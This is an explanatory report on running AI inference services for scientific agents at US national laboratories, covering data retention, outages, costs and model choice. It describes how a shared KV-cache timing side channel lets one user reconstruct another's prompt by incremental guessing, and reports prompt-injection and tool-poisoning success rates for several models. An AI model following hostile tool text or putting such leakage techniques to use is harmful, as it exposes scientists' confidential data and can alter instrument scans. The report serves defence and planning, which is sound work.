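Anyone with an Argonne or ALCF account can log in, and staff at other DOE laboratories can ask for access. Researchers at 12 laboratories who take part in the Genesis Mission, DOE's national AI programme, can use their own institution's login. A university scientist visiting a beamline for a week would apparently need an Argonne or ALCF account first. The number of users rose from 76 in the 2025 paper to about 220 in December 2025. Salim names agents as one reason demand is growing quickly.

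### Other ways to run a service

*AI4EOSC* (Heredia, López García and colleagues, 2025) describes a European platform of the same name for scientific AI, to which several institutions can contribute models. Each institution runs vLLM behind its own copy of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, and a central copy of LiteLLM combines these gateways under one address. An institution can join without adopting Argonne's job system, but a prompt passes through two gateways that different organisations may run.

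AI4EOSC limits each user's daily and per-minute usage, which stops one runaway agent from using up everyone's capacity. At its second-highest level of access, the limit is 20 requests and 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a minute. An agent resends its whole conversation with each request, so once the conversation reaches 10,000 tokens, the agent could make only two requests a minute. Users with full access can instead start a private model on hardware reserved for themselves and chosen colleagues. This is the strongest isolation any of these services offers, though the shared service has larger models.

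DOE's *Supporting Infrastructure for Agentic Frameworks* recommends ExaServe, the department's software for serving models on supercomputers, only to teams that have an allocation of computing time, approved models, staff who can operate it, and plans for logins, rate limits, monitoring and shutting the service down. The guidance warns that a plain proxy in front of ExaServe does not add a login check. A team that overlooks this could leave its model open to anyone who can reach the address.

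Other teams should use DOE's centrally managed Model Access Gateway if it has a suitable model. According to AmSC's *Model Access Gateway (MAG)*, the gateway provides both models and MCP servers, but only to approved Genesis Mission teams, and its features for agentic workflows are not yet active. FedScoop reported from a DOE demonstration that the gateway also offers frontier models. Some prompts may therefore go to the companies that run those models.

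### What the operator can see and keep

An inference service has to read a prompt to answer it. With an agent, the prompt can contain:

- the scientist's questions and unpublished ideas
- the definitions of every connected tool, which may reveal how an instrument works
- tool results, such as logbook entries, images and measurements
- any password or access key that a tool returned or the scientist pasted in.

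Network encryption does not hide the data sent to the model from whoever operates the model server. Keeping passwords inside the tools, as Du and colleagues recommend, protects the passwords, but the rest of the data has to reach the model.

The operator controls what happens to the text afterwards. FIRST records "all user activities" in its gateway's database, and the model servers on Sophia keep a local log. Neither description makes clear whether the logs contain full prompts. ALCF's user guide gives no retention period. Under Argonne National Laboratory's *Information Technology Access Agreement* (2024), the laboratory may monitor anything users do, and users have "no expectation of privacy".

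Berkeley Lab has a similar rule for CBORG, its own AI service. Under LBNL's *Privacy and Terms of Use*, users consent to laboratory or DOE staff recording, inspecting and disclosing their activity. Such terms are common on government computers and don't mean that staff routinely read prompts, but a scientist with a competitor's confidential sample would want to know who can read them.

European services promise more. AI4EOSC says that it keeps no data and erases a chat when the user deletes it. EGI says that its *FedLLM* service, built from the same components, neither retains user data nor trains on it. CERIT-SC, a Czech computing centre, says that its chat website doesn't log requests and replies by default. For sensitive data, it recommends that users connect their own software, which bypasses the website's storage. Users have no easy way to check these promises.

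Deleting a record from the main database may not remove every copy. ALCF's *Production Best Practices*, a guide for anyone who installs FIRST, includes a sample script that keeps daily database backups for 30 days and recommends monthly archives at another site. If a facility followed this advice and its database contained prompts, a deleted prompt could remain in the backups for a month or more, so a retention rule has to cover backups too.

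Short retention makes it harder to investigate problems. A facility's tool servers handle every call and result, so their logs could provide most of the activity record that the workshop wanted. The inference service could then record only the user, time, model and length of each request. Staff would lose the model's reasoning, which might explain why an agent made a bad tool call, but far less private text would accumulate in one place.

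### When a shared cache reveals a prompt

Even if nobody keeps a log, one user may be able to learn about another's prompt by measuring how quickly the service replies.

When a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, the server can reuse stored results, known as the key-value cache, and reply sooner. On a shared service, the earlier prompt may have come from another user. The sender can therefore infer from a fast reply that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

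At a beamline, many prompts would begin with the same instructions and tool definitions, which every user of those tools already has. An attacker would only need to guess what comes next. They might send "Image the battery sample" and "Image the solar cell sample" and see which gets the faster reply. They could then extend the correct guess a little at a time to reconstruct more of the prompt.

Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, tested a small model on vLLM 0.26.0 and the same type of processor that Sophia uses. When the beginning of a prompt was in the cache, the reply started in about 22% of the usual time. Addagada also summarises three published attacks that succeeded up to 100% of the time on unprotected servers. Their success rates depended on the cache's design and the structure of the prompts.

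An attack would probably be harder at ALCF. The attacker would need an account, and the gateway would record their requests. They would also have to use the same copy of the model as the victim before the server discarded the victim's text. On Sophia, the relay adds delays that may hide a timing difference of a fraction of a second. Repeating a guess doesn't help much, because the first attempt puts the guessed text in the cache. Competition for the hardware also blurs the timings. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) examines this effect.

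These obstacles are side effects, though, and could disappear as the service improves. A direct connection keeps prompts out of Amazon's cloud and makes agents faster, but it may also make the timings easier to read. Tanikanti and colleagues mention no protection against this attack or test for it.

### What separate caches cost

The simplest fix is to give each user a separate cache. vLLM can do this with a salt, an extra value that it mixes into the label of each stored piece of text, so only requests with the same salt match. *Mirage* (2026) notes that separate caches remove the timing signal between users but lose the savings from text the users share.

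For agents, the loss may be smaller than it sounds. Suppose 20 scientists use the same 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool definitions, and each adds a private request of 500 tokens. With a shared cache, the server processes 20,000 tokens:

10,000 + 20 × 500 = 20,000.

With separate caches, it processes 210,000:

20 × (10,000 + 500) = 210,000.

That is more than ten times as much work. But each agent makes many more requests in the same conversation, and it can reuse its own earlier text either way. If each agent makes 30 more requests of 500 new tokens, both totals rise by 300,000, so the server processes 510,000 tokens instead of 320,000, or about 1.6 times as many. It also needs memory for 20 copies of the instructions, so it may have to discard old text sooner.

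Addagada proposes applying the salt only where prompts begin to differ, so that the common instructions stay shared and the scientist's request is private. This would keep an estimated 93% of the cache's benefit, but the estimate comes from a simulation. It also assumes that the server can tell where the private part begins. At a facility this might be easy, since staff write the common part.

SafeKV uses software to judge which text is sensitive and shares only the rest. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that SafeKV stopped more than 94% of timing attacks on average and handled up to 2.66 times as many requests as separate caches did. Nobody has tested its detector against attackers who adapt to it. It might flag a name or password but miss a secret such as a sample's composition. *Isonomy* (2026) aims to isolate every request at nearly the speed of full sharing.

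All these fixes require the model server to identify which user sent each request. FIRST's gateway contacts Sophia under a single identity for all users, so it would have to attach a different salt for each scientist. Commercial relays can have the same problem, which *KeyPooling* (2026) examines. A facility that turned on separate caches without passing users' identities to the model server would gain no protection.

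### Flaws in the server and the gateway

A flaw in the model server could expose much more than a cache does, because the server holds every current user's prompt in memory. One vLLM flaw, CVE-2025-62164, let a specially built request crash the server and possibly run the sender's code. The vLLM developers fixed it in version 0.11.1.

FIRST's rule about registered functions might not stop such an attack, because the harmful request could arrive through a permitted function. The gateway might stop it by rejecting unusual fields. If the attack succeeded on Sophia, the code would presumably run with the shared service account's permissions.

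Staff have to install security fixes quickly, but restarting a server interrupts everyone using that model, and large models take time to load. Running two copies lets staff update one while the other keeps serving users. This is practical for a popular small model, but a model with 405 billion parameters can need 800 gigabytes of memory or more, so each copy can take up several of Sophia's nodes.

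The gateway is also a target, because it holds the credentials for everything behind it. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says these versions searched for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to an address that only looked official. According to FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the attack to PyPI, version 1.82.8 contained a file that ran automatically and could spread to Kubernetes clusters, which many organisations use to run their services.

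LiteLLM's developers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they used in their release process. Attackers had compromised the scanner and apparently used stolen credentials to publish the packages.

Accounts differ on how long the compromised packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* puts the upload at 10:39 and the quarantine at 13:38, about three hours later. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 without fixing the version to check for compromise. An administrator should use the longest of these periods when checking for affected installations.

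AI4EOSC and EGI both use LiteLLM, but the attack did not necessarily affect them. LiteLLM's official container image was safe because it pinned its dependencies, and so were installations that stayed on an older version. FIRST has its own gateway, but even a facility that doesn't use LiteLLM directly could have received the bad version through an agent framework or MCP server that depends on it. The inference service and the tools therefore need the same rules for pinning dependencies and delaying updates, and in this case a one-day delay would have been enough to avoid the bad version.

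### Outages and crowded hardware

A request to Sophia needs Globus Auth, the gateway, Globus Compute, the cluster and the model server. For illustration, suppose that each works 99.5% of the time and that they fail independently. All five would work together only

0.995⁵ = 97.5%

of the time, which means about 18 hours of interruptions in a 30-day month. A direct connection removes one of the five and reduces this to about 14 hours. Neither Tanikanti and colleagues nor ALCF's user guide gives the service's real uptime.

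FIRST includes scripts that restart a failed model server, but in December 2025 its developers still listed resilience to model failures as future work. *Production Best Practices* suggests that other installations plan to restore the service within two hours and lose at most one hour of data. These figures are not measurements of ALCF's performance.

Crowding can look like an outage to users. If five teams each load a different model that fills a node, a sixth team may have to wait until one of those models goes unused for two hours or reaches its 24-hour limit. As of June 2026, users could not cancel a batch job themselves and had to write to the staff, so a mistaken job could occupy hardware until someone read the message. ALCF offers reservations on request, so a beamline could book them to coincide with its scheduled experiments.

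Agents have some problems that people using a chat page rarely encounter. Salim warns that long agent sessions can time out because the service's support for streaming (sending a reply as the model writes it) still needs work. ALCF also limits each request to 10 megabytes, and images grow by about a third when a harness encodes them as text. Unless the harness removes old images, an agent that resends its whole conversation could exceed the limit after eight one-megabyte images and fail partway through an experiment.

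A fallback model can keep the agent working, but it has to meet the same data rules as the facility's model. If a harness switched to a commercial model during an outage, it would send the whole conversation to that model's provider, including results that the scientist had chosen the facility's service to protect. At an instrument, it may be safer for the agent to stop. The control software should finish or abandon the current scan without needing another reply from the model.

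### Who carries each risk

| Risk | When the facility runs the model |
|---|---|
| A model company keeps prompts or trains on them | Removed, unless the gateway forwards requests to a company |
| A relay or cloud provider handles the data | Remains on Sophia, removed by a direct connection |
| Logs keep private text too long | Moves to facility staff |
| Users learn about each other's prompts | Moves to facility staff |
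| Attackers exploit the server or gateway | Moves to facility staff |
| The service fails or runs out of capacity | Moves to facility staff |
| A tool steals a user's token | Unchanged |
| A poisoned definition misleads the model | Unchanged |

Moving the risks to a facility can make them smaller, but only if its staff have time to manage them. A large company has more engineers to watch for attacks, but it also serves millions of strangers. A facility knows its users and can remove one who misbehaves. It can also choose stricter settings than a company would, such as separate caches, because it does not have to profit from each request.

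For most scientists, the clearest benefit of facility-run inference is that they don't have to send unpublished data to a model company. To be sure of this, they would need to know the full route a request takes, including relays and fallbacks, and how long each operator on that route keeps the request. ALCF could provide much of this information by publishing how long it retains data, how it separates users' caches, and what Globus Compute can read.

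## What a facility gains and loses by its choice of model

A facility that runs its own inference service can offer only models whose weights it can obtain. These exclude the most capable models, so a scientist who keeps data on site usually works with a weaker agent. In their report on the Berkeley workshop, Hellert and colleagues call for services that "balance capability with security requirements" and recommend adding commercial models where security permits.

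### Three ways to provide a model

The first option is to run open-weight models on the facility's own machines, as ALCF does at Argonne. No model company sees the prompts, staff decide when a model changes, and users pay nothing per token. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York is testing a similar service. *The Brookhaven AI Inference (BRAIN) Platform* (Lin, 2026) lists data security and the rising cost of commercial models among the reasons for building it.

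A facility can instead buy access to commercial models and pass all requests through its own gateway. Users get the strongest models without the facility having to run them, and the laboratory negotiates one contract. Argonne's gateway, Argo, opened in December 2023 as a chat page and later added an interface for programs (Argonne National Laboratory, 2025). A helper program, *argo-proxy*, lets harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex CLI use Argo, but only from Argonne's network or through a VPN. The software company Ask Sage (2025) announced that Argonne had adopted its platform as the preferred AI service for the whole laboratory, but Argo is still in use. In September 2026, Du and colleagues described AutoPILOT, a beamline assistant that runs on it.

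The third choice is a mixture, as at Berkeley Lab, where CBORG offers open models from the laboratory's own data centre alongside commercial ones. CBORG's front page still lists OpenAI's o1 and a test version of Grok 3, so it is a poor guide to the current list. Berkeley Lab's *Cloud Provider Terms of Service* are more recent and cover Gemini, Claude, Grok and open-weight models that Google hosts.

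The accelerator agent at the Advanced Light Source uses both local and commercial models. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) describes a local model that runs on one computer inside the control room network, and access to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through CBORG. An operator must approve every write to the control system, whichever model proposed it. CBORG's terms exclude critical infrastructure, so a facility that copied this design would need to determine whether its accelerator falls into that category.

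### What a security approval covers

US agencies can generally use only cloud services approved under FedRAMP, a government programme that checks a service's security controls. Approval applies to a particular cloud service, so a laboratory may be able to use a model through one provider but not another. The programme does not test whether the model follows instructions in hostile text. The workshop report lists FedRAMP and limits on vendors among the constraints on deploying agents.

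Scientists have to check what data a service is approved to hold, even when its models run on site. Berkeley Lab has not cleared CBORG for material under a non-disclosure agreement, data from joint research with companies, or controlled unclassified information (government information that is not secret but needs protection). This restriction covers the whole service, including the models in Berkeley's own building. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, by contrast, says it accepts controlled unclassified information on its gateway to commercial models.

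It can be hard to tell what data users may send to a hosted model. Berkeley Lab's *About the CBorg AI Portal* describes the service as acceptable for "prudent-to-protect" and pre-publication data, but the lab's privacy page tells users not to process prudent-to-protect information. According to the privacy page, commercial providers generally agree by contract not to train on the data, but they may keep some of it, and their staff may review it for abuse.

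Approval can also depend on who made the model. Under DOE guidance that LLNL cites, laboratories may not run any DeepSeek model, even from downloaded weights with no connection to the company. LLNL warns that a permitted model may also be a problem if its developers trained it on a banned model's output. Brookhaven goes further and describes its catalogue as "US Models Only". By contrast, the University of Minnesota's *Models, Pricing, and Limits* lists DeepSeek's V4 models as approved for public data and one class of private data.

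Minnesota's list shows each model's price and permitted data classes, which a gateway needs to route requests by sensitivity. Routing is harder for an agent than for a chat page because a session can begin with a public question and then receive an unpublished measurement from a tool. The harness resends the whole conversation with every request, so once private data enters, every later request has to go to a model approved for that data.

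Software could judge each tool result separately, but small error rates add up. If it mislabels 1% of private results as public, a session with 30 such results has a

1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26%

chance of at least one mistake. It would be safer to label each tool in advance. Any session that can search the facility's logbook would count as private from the start, even if the scientist never searches it.

### How far behind are the open models?

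Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. In early December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. If Ergo is typical of American open models, a rule like Brookhaven's roughly doubles the delay. DOE may eventually fill this gap itself. Bennet (2026), in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that the department asked industry in August for advice on building such models.

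Long tasks show a similar gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from METR, a research group that measures models by how long their tasks would take a skilled person. Open models were about 4.4 months behind in September, while the length of task that closed models could finish half the time doubled every 5.5 months. At any given date, closed models could therefore handle tasks

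2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74

times as long. When a closed model manages 12 hours of work, an open one manages about seven. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but it reports the gap against its own side. It also finds that open models were improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months.

Two studies of computer security tasks, which also require many steps, found slightly longer lags for open-weight models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran models on 70 tasks and found GLM-5.2 level with closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro level with one released five months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag for the newer GLM-5.3.

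These figures describe the best open models, which facilities often don't serve. The Argonne catalogue that Salim presented in August had no Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek model. Its general-purpose models included OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, and Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025. A model also falls further behind the longer a facility keeps it. One that was four months behind at release is about 20 months behind after 16 months of service. Newer arrivals such as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra narrow the gap if facilities keep adding them.

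In Brookhaven's tests of the models it serves, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 0.94 overall and Gemma 4 scored 0.92. The tests consisted of science and reading questions, grammar judgements, short Python programs and simple instructions, so a high score doesn't show that a model can keep track of a 50-step experiment.

The way a facility serves a model can limit it too. Llama 4 Scout can read up to 10 million tokens at once, but Brookhaven's installation allows only 32,000. An agent that starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and adds 2,000 at each step would reach that limit after 11 steps. In June, 14 of the 24 chat models on Argonne's Sophia cluster supported tool calling, according to ALCF. Argonne's AuroraGPT and the astronomy model AstroSage did not, so an agent could send them questions but couldn't use either as its main model.

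The gap matters less for short jobs. Berkeley Lab recommends its own models or cheaper commercial ones for summarising, cleaning and translating documents, and advanced models for difficult reasoning and code. The Advanced Light Source's agent uses a small model to turn phrases such as "last three days" into dates.

### Which models are easier to misdirect

Keeping a model on site protects prompts from a model company, but it does not stop the model from following a hostile tool description. In the tool-poisoning tests by Shaikh and Montaruli, attacks succeeded in 669 of 1,593 runs (42%) on three models in Argonne's catalogue (gpt-oss-120b, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 4 Maverick), and in 20 of 1,522 runs (1.3%) on the three newest Claude models.

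Other results from the same tests show that open weights are not the cause. Amazon's Nova Pro, a commercial model, did worst of the ten in the earlier table, and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 was among the best. Resistance probably depends more on how the developer trained the model than on whether its weights are open.

Government tests support this. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried publicly available hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. It judged the model "probably more robust" than other open-weight models. But GLM comes from the Chinese company Z.ai, so Brookhaven's rule would exclude it. A DOE laboratory may therefore have to give up the most resistant open-weight model for reasons unrelated to prompt injection.

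CAISI also found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable than leading American ones to hostile text in outside data, such as emails and websites. This seems to conflict with DeepSeek-R1's low attack success rate in the tool-poisoning tests, but the model versions and attacks differed. A model may also resist hostile text better in one place than another, so a facility should test its model against hostile text in both tool definitions and tool results.

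Open weights help attackers prepare, because anyone can download the model a facility uses and refine an attack on it in private, with full access to its internal calculations. An attacker who practises on a commercial model has to send requests to its vendor, which may notice. Open weights also let the facility's staff retrain the model or inspect its internal signals for signs of an attack, though they would have to do that work themselves.

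An on-site model can therefore leak the very data that the facility kept on site. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 agent sessions meet a hostile tool description. At the measured rates, gpt-oss-120b would follow about four of them and Claude Opus 4.8 about 0.15. To bring the first figure down to the second, the facility's run-time limits would have to stop

1 − 1.5/38.1 = 96%

of the successful attacks. Blocking outside connections might achieve that for stolen files. It would do much less against a false instruction about step size, which does its damage inside the facility.

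These risks differ in kind, so a facility cannot choose a model on hijacking rates alone. The vendor of a commercial model receives the data from all 10,000 sessions, under a contract that restricts its use, while a thief might receive the data from a few sessions run on the on-site model. A company that forbids any disclosure of its sample would reject the commercial model regardless of how often such thefts occurred. A scientist whose data will be public in a month might reasonably prefer it.

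### Why fixed weights can still give different answers

Argonne promotes its service partly on stability. MeriTalk summarises the laboratory's case as being that commercial frontier models "may change without notice". A vendor can also retire a model, but a facility that has downloaded the weights can keep running the model for as long as it has the hardware. LLNL tells its users to record the exact version and, where possible, a checksum of the weight files.

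Keeping a model fixed also preserves its weaknesses. In the tool-poisoning tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed hostile text over seven times as often as Claude Sonnet 5, so a user who stayed with the older model would have missed a large improvement. An update can also make a model more likely to follow hostile text, as it did between Mistral Large 2 and 3. With fixed weights, staff can test the new model before anyone depends on it.

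Even then, the same question can get a different answer. Models normally choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Setting it to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but small differences in arithmetic remain and can still change the answer. Berkeley Lab's advice nonetheless describes a model at temperature zero as deterministic, "producing repeatable outputs".

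A scientist's answer from a model may depend slightly on how busy the service is. The server handles several users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a different total. For example, on a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101.

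Usually the difference is too small to matter. But if the model gives step sizes of 0.5 and 0.2 nearly equal scores, a tiny change can reverse the choice, and everything the agent does afterwards is then based on a different scan.

Larger differences come from how a facility serves the model. Argonne serves gpt-oss-120b with vLLM on Sophia's NVIDIA processors and with another program on Metis's SambaNova processors. It also serves a compressed version of Trinity-Large-Thinking, whereas Berkeley runs its models at 16-bit precision to preserve quality. A new version of the server software or a change in how it formats tool definitions can also alter the results. ALCF lets users look up the serving configuration of many models, and a careful scientist would save it with the data.

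For an experiment, being able to repeat the agent's actions matters more than being able to reproduce its text. Hellert and colleagues describe how the Advanced Light Source's agent saves its scripts, results and logs from every run, so another researcher can rerun the analysis without any model. Those files would remain useful after a vendor retired the model that produced them.

### When the harness switches models

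Moving an agent to another model takes little programming. The Department of Energy reports that a team at a hackathon in April moved the Advanced Light Source's knowledge agent to Argonne's inference service, rebuilt it on a new framework and deployed it on a supercomputer in one afternoon. Testing whether the agent still behaves well takes longer, and an automatic fallback to another model leaves no time for that testing.

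Du and colleagues suggest that a harness retry a failed request before falling back to a local model. They want the user to see or approve the switch, partly because the two models may act differently on the same information. At the Bionanoprobe, an X-ray microscope at the Advanced Photon Source, their software for finding regions to scan keeps a record that a fallback model can use. The record contains the purpose of the experiment, the current settings, selected feedback and a list of finished scans, and each model job receives the last ten events. Du and colleagues caution that anything not in the record is lost in the switch, and that the new model may not behave like the old one.

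A hidden switch can also undo the security testing. If a harness used Claude Opus 4.8 for 95% of sessions and gpt-oss-120b for the other 5%, its average rate of following the tested attacks would be

0.95 × 1.5% + 0.05 × 38.1% = 3.3%,

more than twice the rate of Opus alone. The fallback would account for over half of the successful attacks. An attacker who could overload the main service might even cause the switch on purpose.

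If the switch is from a local model to a commercial one, the scientist's approval protects confidential data only if the screen shows which company would receive the conversation. A notice that reads "primary model unavailable, continue?" would not be enough.

After any switch between models, a sensible harness would drop to read-only access until someone confirmed the next step. A facility could also do without a fallback. For example, AutoPILOT is an optional assistant in B-PILOT, a graphical program for planning and running scans. If Argo is unreachable, the scientist loses the assistant but can keep using B-PILOT.

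### What a long agent run costs

Commercial model prices have fallen, yet facilities complain of rising bills. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than the models they replaced (Willison, 2026). Murat Keçeli, a computational scientist at Argonne, attributes the rising bills to the large number of tokens agents use (Gaulin, *Argonne National Laboratory Launches Large-Scale AI Inference Service for Open Science*).

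Take an invented run of 50 model calls. It starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool definitions. Each call then adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, of which the model writes 500. Since the harness resends everything each time, the input comes to

50 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 2,950,000 tokens,

although only 108,000 of them are new. The model's output is 25,000 tokens.

Most of the bill depends on the vendor's price for repeated text. Cached input for Astra costs $0.40 per million tokens. The table compares this with the price that DigitalOcean's *Inference Pricing* lists for gpt-oss-120b, one of the models that Argonne serves. The last column shows how many runs $500 would buy, since LLNL normally caps each user's commercial spending at that amount per year.

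| Model | Cost of the run | Runs for $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, nothing cached | $24.60 | 20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, all repeated text cached | $3.00 | 166 |
| gpt-oss-120b, nothing cached | $0.31 | 1,600 |

A harness that keeps changing the beginning of its prompt could thus cost eight times as much to run for the same work. For this reason, Du and colleagues advise putting stable instructions and tool definitions first.

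On-site models have no charge per token, but the hardware costs money. Berkeley Lab (2024) spent $1.2 million to $1.5 million on hardware for its own models. Spread over four years, the midpoint is about $340,000 a year before electricity and staff. That would pay for roughly 310 cached Astra runs a day, or 3,000 runs a day of gpt-oss-120b from a cloud company. A busy laboratory might need 310 runs a day, but few would need 3,000, so a facility that wants only cheap tokens should probably rent an open model. Owning the hardware makes more sense if the facility needs the privacy or already has idle processors.

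The cheaper model may also fail more often. Suppose Astra finished 80% of runs and gpt-oss-120b 40%, and each failure took $10 of a scientist's time to sort out. Including failed attempts, a finished task would cost about $6 with Astra and $16 with gpt-oss-120b. These success rates are hypothetical, but market data support the same conclusion. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) found that an open-weight model was the best available at only 3% of budgets in October, down from 41% in June. Such rapid change is also a reason to avoid long contracts.

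### Three tasks, three choices

A facility might use an agent for three jobs: analysing unpublished measurements of a company's battery, collecting reference values from published papers, and running overnight scans with the imaginary `aps2idd.acquire_image` tool.

| Consideration | Company's battery data | Published papers | Overnight scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | On site | No preference | Depends on the sample |
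| Skill at long tasks | Commercial | Commercial | Commercial |
| Resistance to hostile text | Commercial | Commercial | Commercial |
| Control over model changes | On site | Little effect | On site |
| Access from an isolated network | Little effect | Little effect | On site |
| Cost | On site, if hardware is available | Cheapest model that does the job | Small compared with lost beam time |

The battery data should stay on site, because a more capable model would not justify breaking the agreement with the company. The service must also be cleared for such data, and CBORG is not. Since the model may be easy to misdirect, the agent should have only the facility's own analysis tools and no internet access. If the agent cannot do the analysis, a person should do it, unless the company agrees to the use of a commercial service.

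A strong commercial model is the better choice for the published papers. They are not confidential, and the agent needs to resist hostile text because it will read many web pages and files written by strangers. If the job is only to pull one number from each of 100,000 papers, a cheaper model could do most of it and pass the doubtful cases to the stronger one.

The choice is hardest for the overnight scans, where dividing the work may be better than using one model for all of it. During the day, a commercial model could write the scan plan from a description without confidential details, and the scientist could check it. At night, ordinary code would run the plan, and a fixed on-site model would make only small decisions, such as whether to repeat a blurred image. That model would have few tools and receive little outside text, which would reduce its exposure to prompt injection. The control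 system's limits would apply throughout. If the on-site model failed its tests on a simulated instrument, the facility could use a commercial model through a gateway that the beamline can reach, and stop the scans if the connection failed.

### A test that would settle the dispute

Most published comparisons use the best open models, ordinary office or programming tasks, and attacks that developers may have seen. Facilities need a comparison of the models they can offer. It would test four set-ups with the same harness, tools and simulated instrument: the facility's current on-site model, the best open-weight model its rules allow, the best commercial model on its gateway, and a router that chooses between on-site and commercial models by sensitivity.

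The tasks should come from real logbooks and range from a five-minute lookup to a full night of scans. Half of the runs would include hostile text in a tool definition or result. The attackers would get the same number of hours to adapt to each set-up, and could download the open models for practice. Each private file would contain a unique marker, so the organisers could tell whether its contents had reached a vendor, an attacker or a log that should not hold them. They would also count finished tasks, altered scans, dollars spent and minutes of staff time, in runs with and without the facility's run-time limits.

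The organisers would need about 290 runs per model to distinguish a 70% task completion rate from an 80% one, or somewhat fewer if both models attempt the same tasks. Repeating the test monthly for half a year, without adjusting the harness, would show how much the commercial models change and whether the fixed ones stay the same.

If the on-site model caused no more harm than the commercial one with the run-time limits on, the facility could choose between them on confidentiality, skill and cost. If it still altered more scans than the commercial model, its privacy would be a poor reason to let it control an instrument. The router would be worth the extra complexity only if it finished more tasks than the on-site model alone and no private markers reached a vendor.
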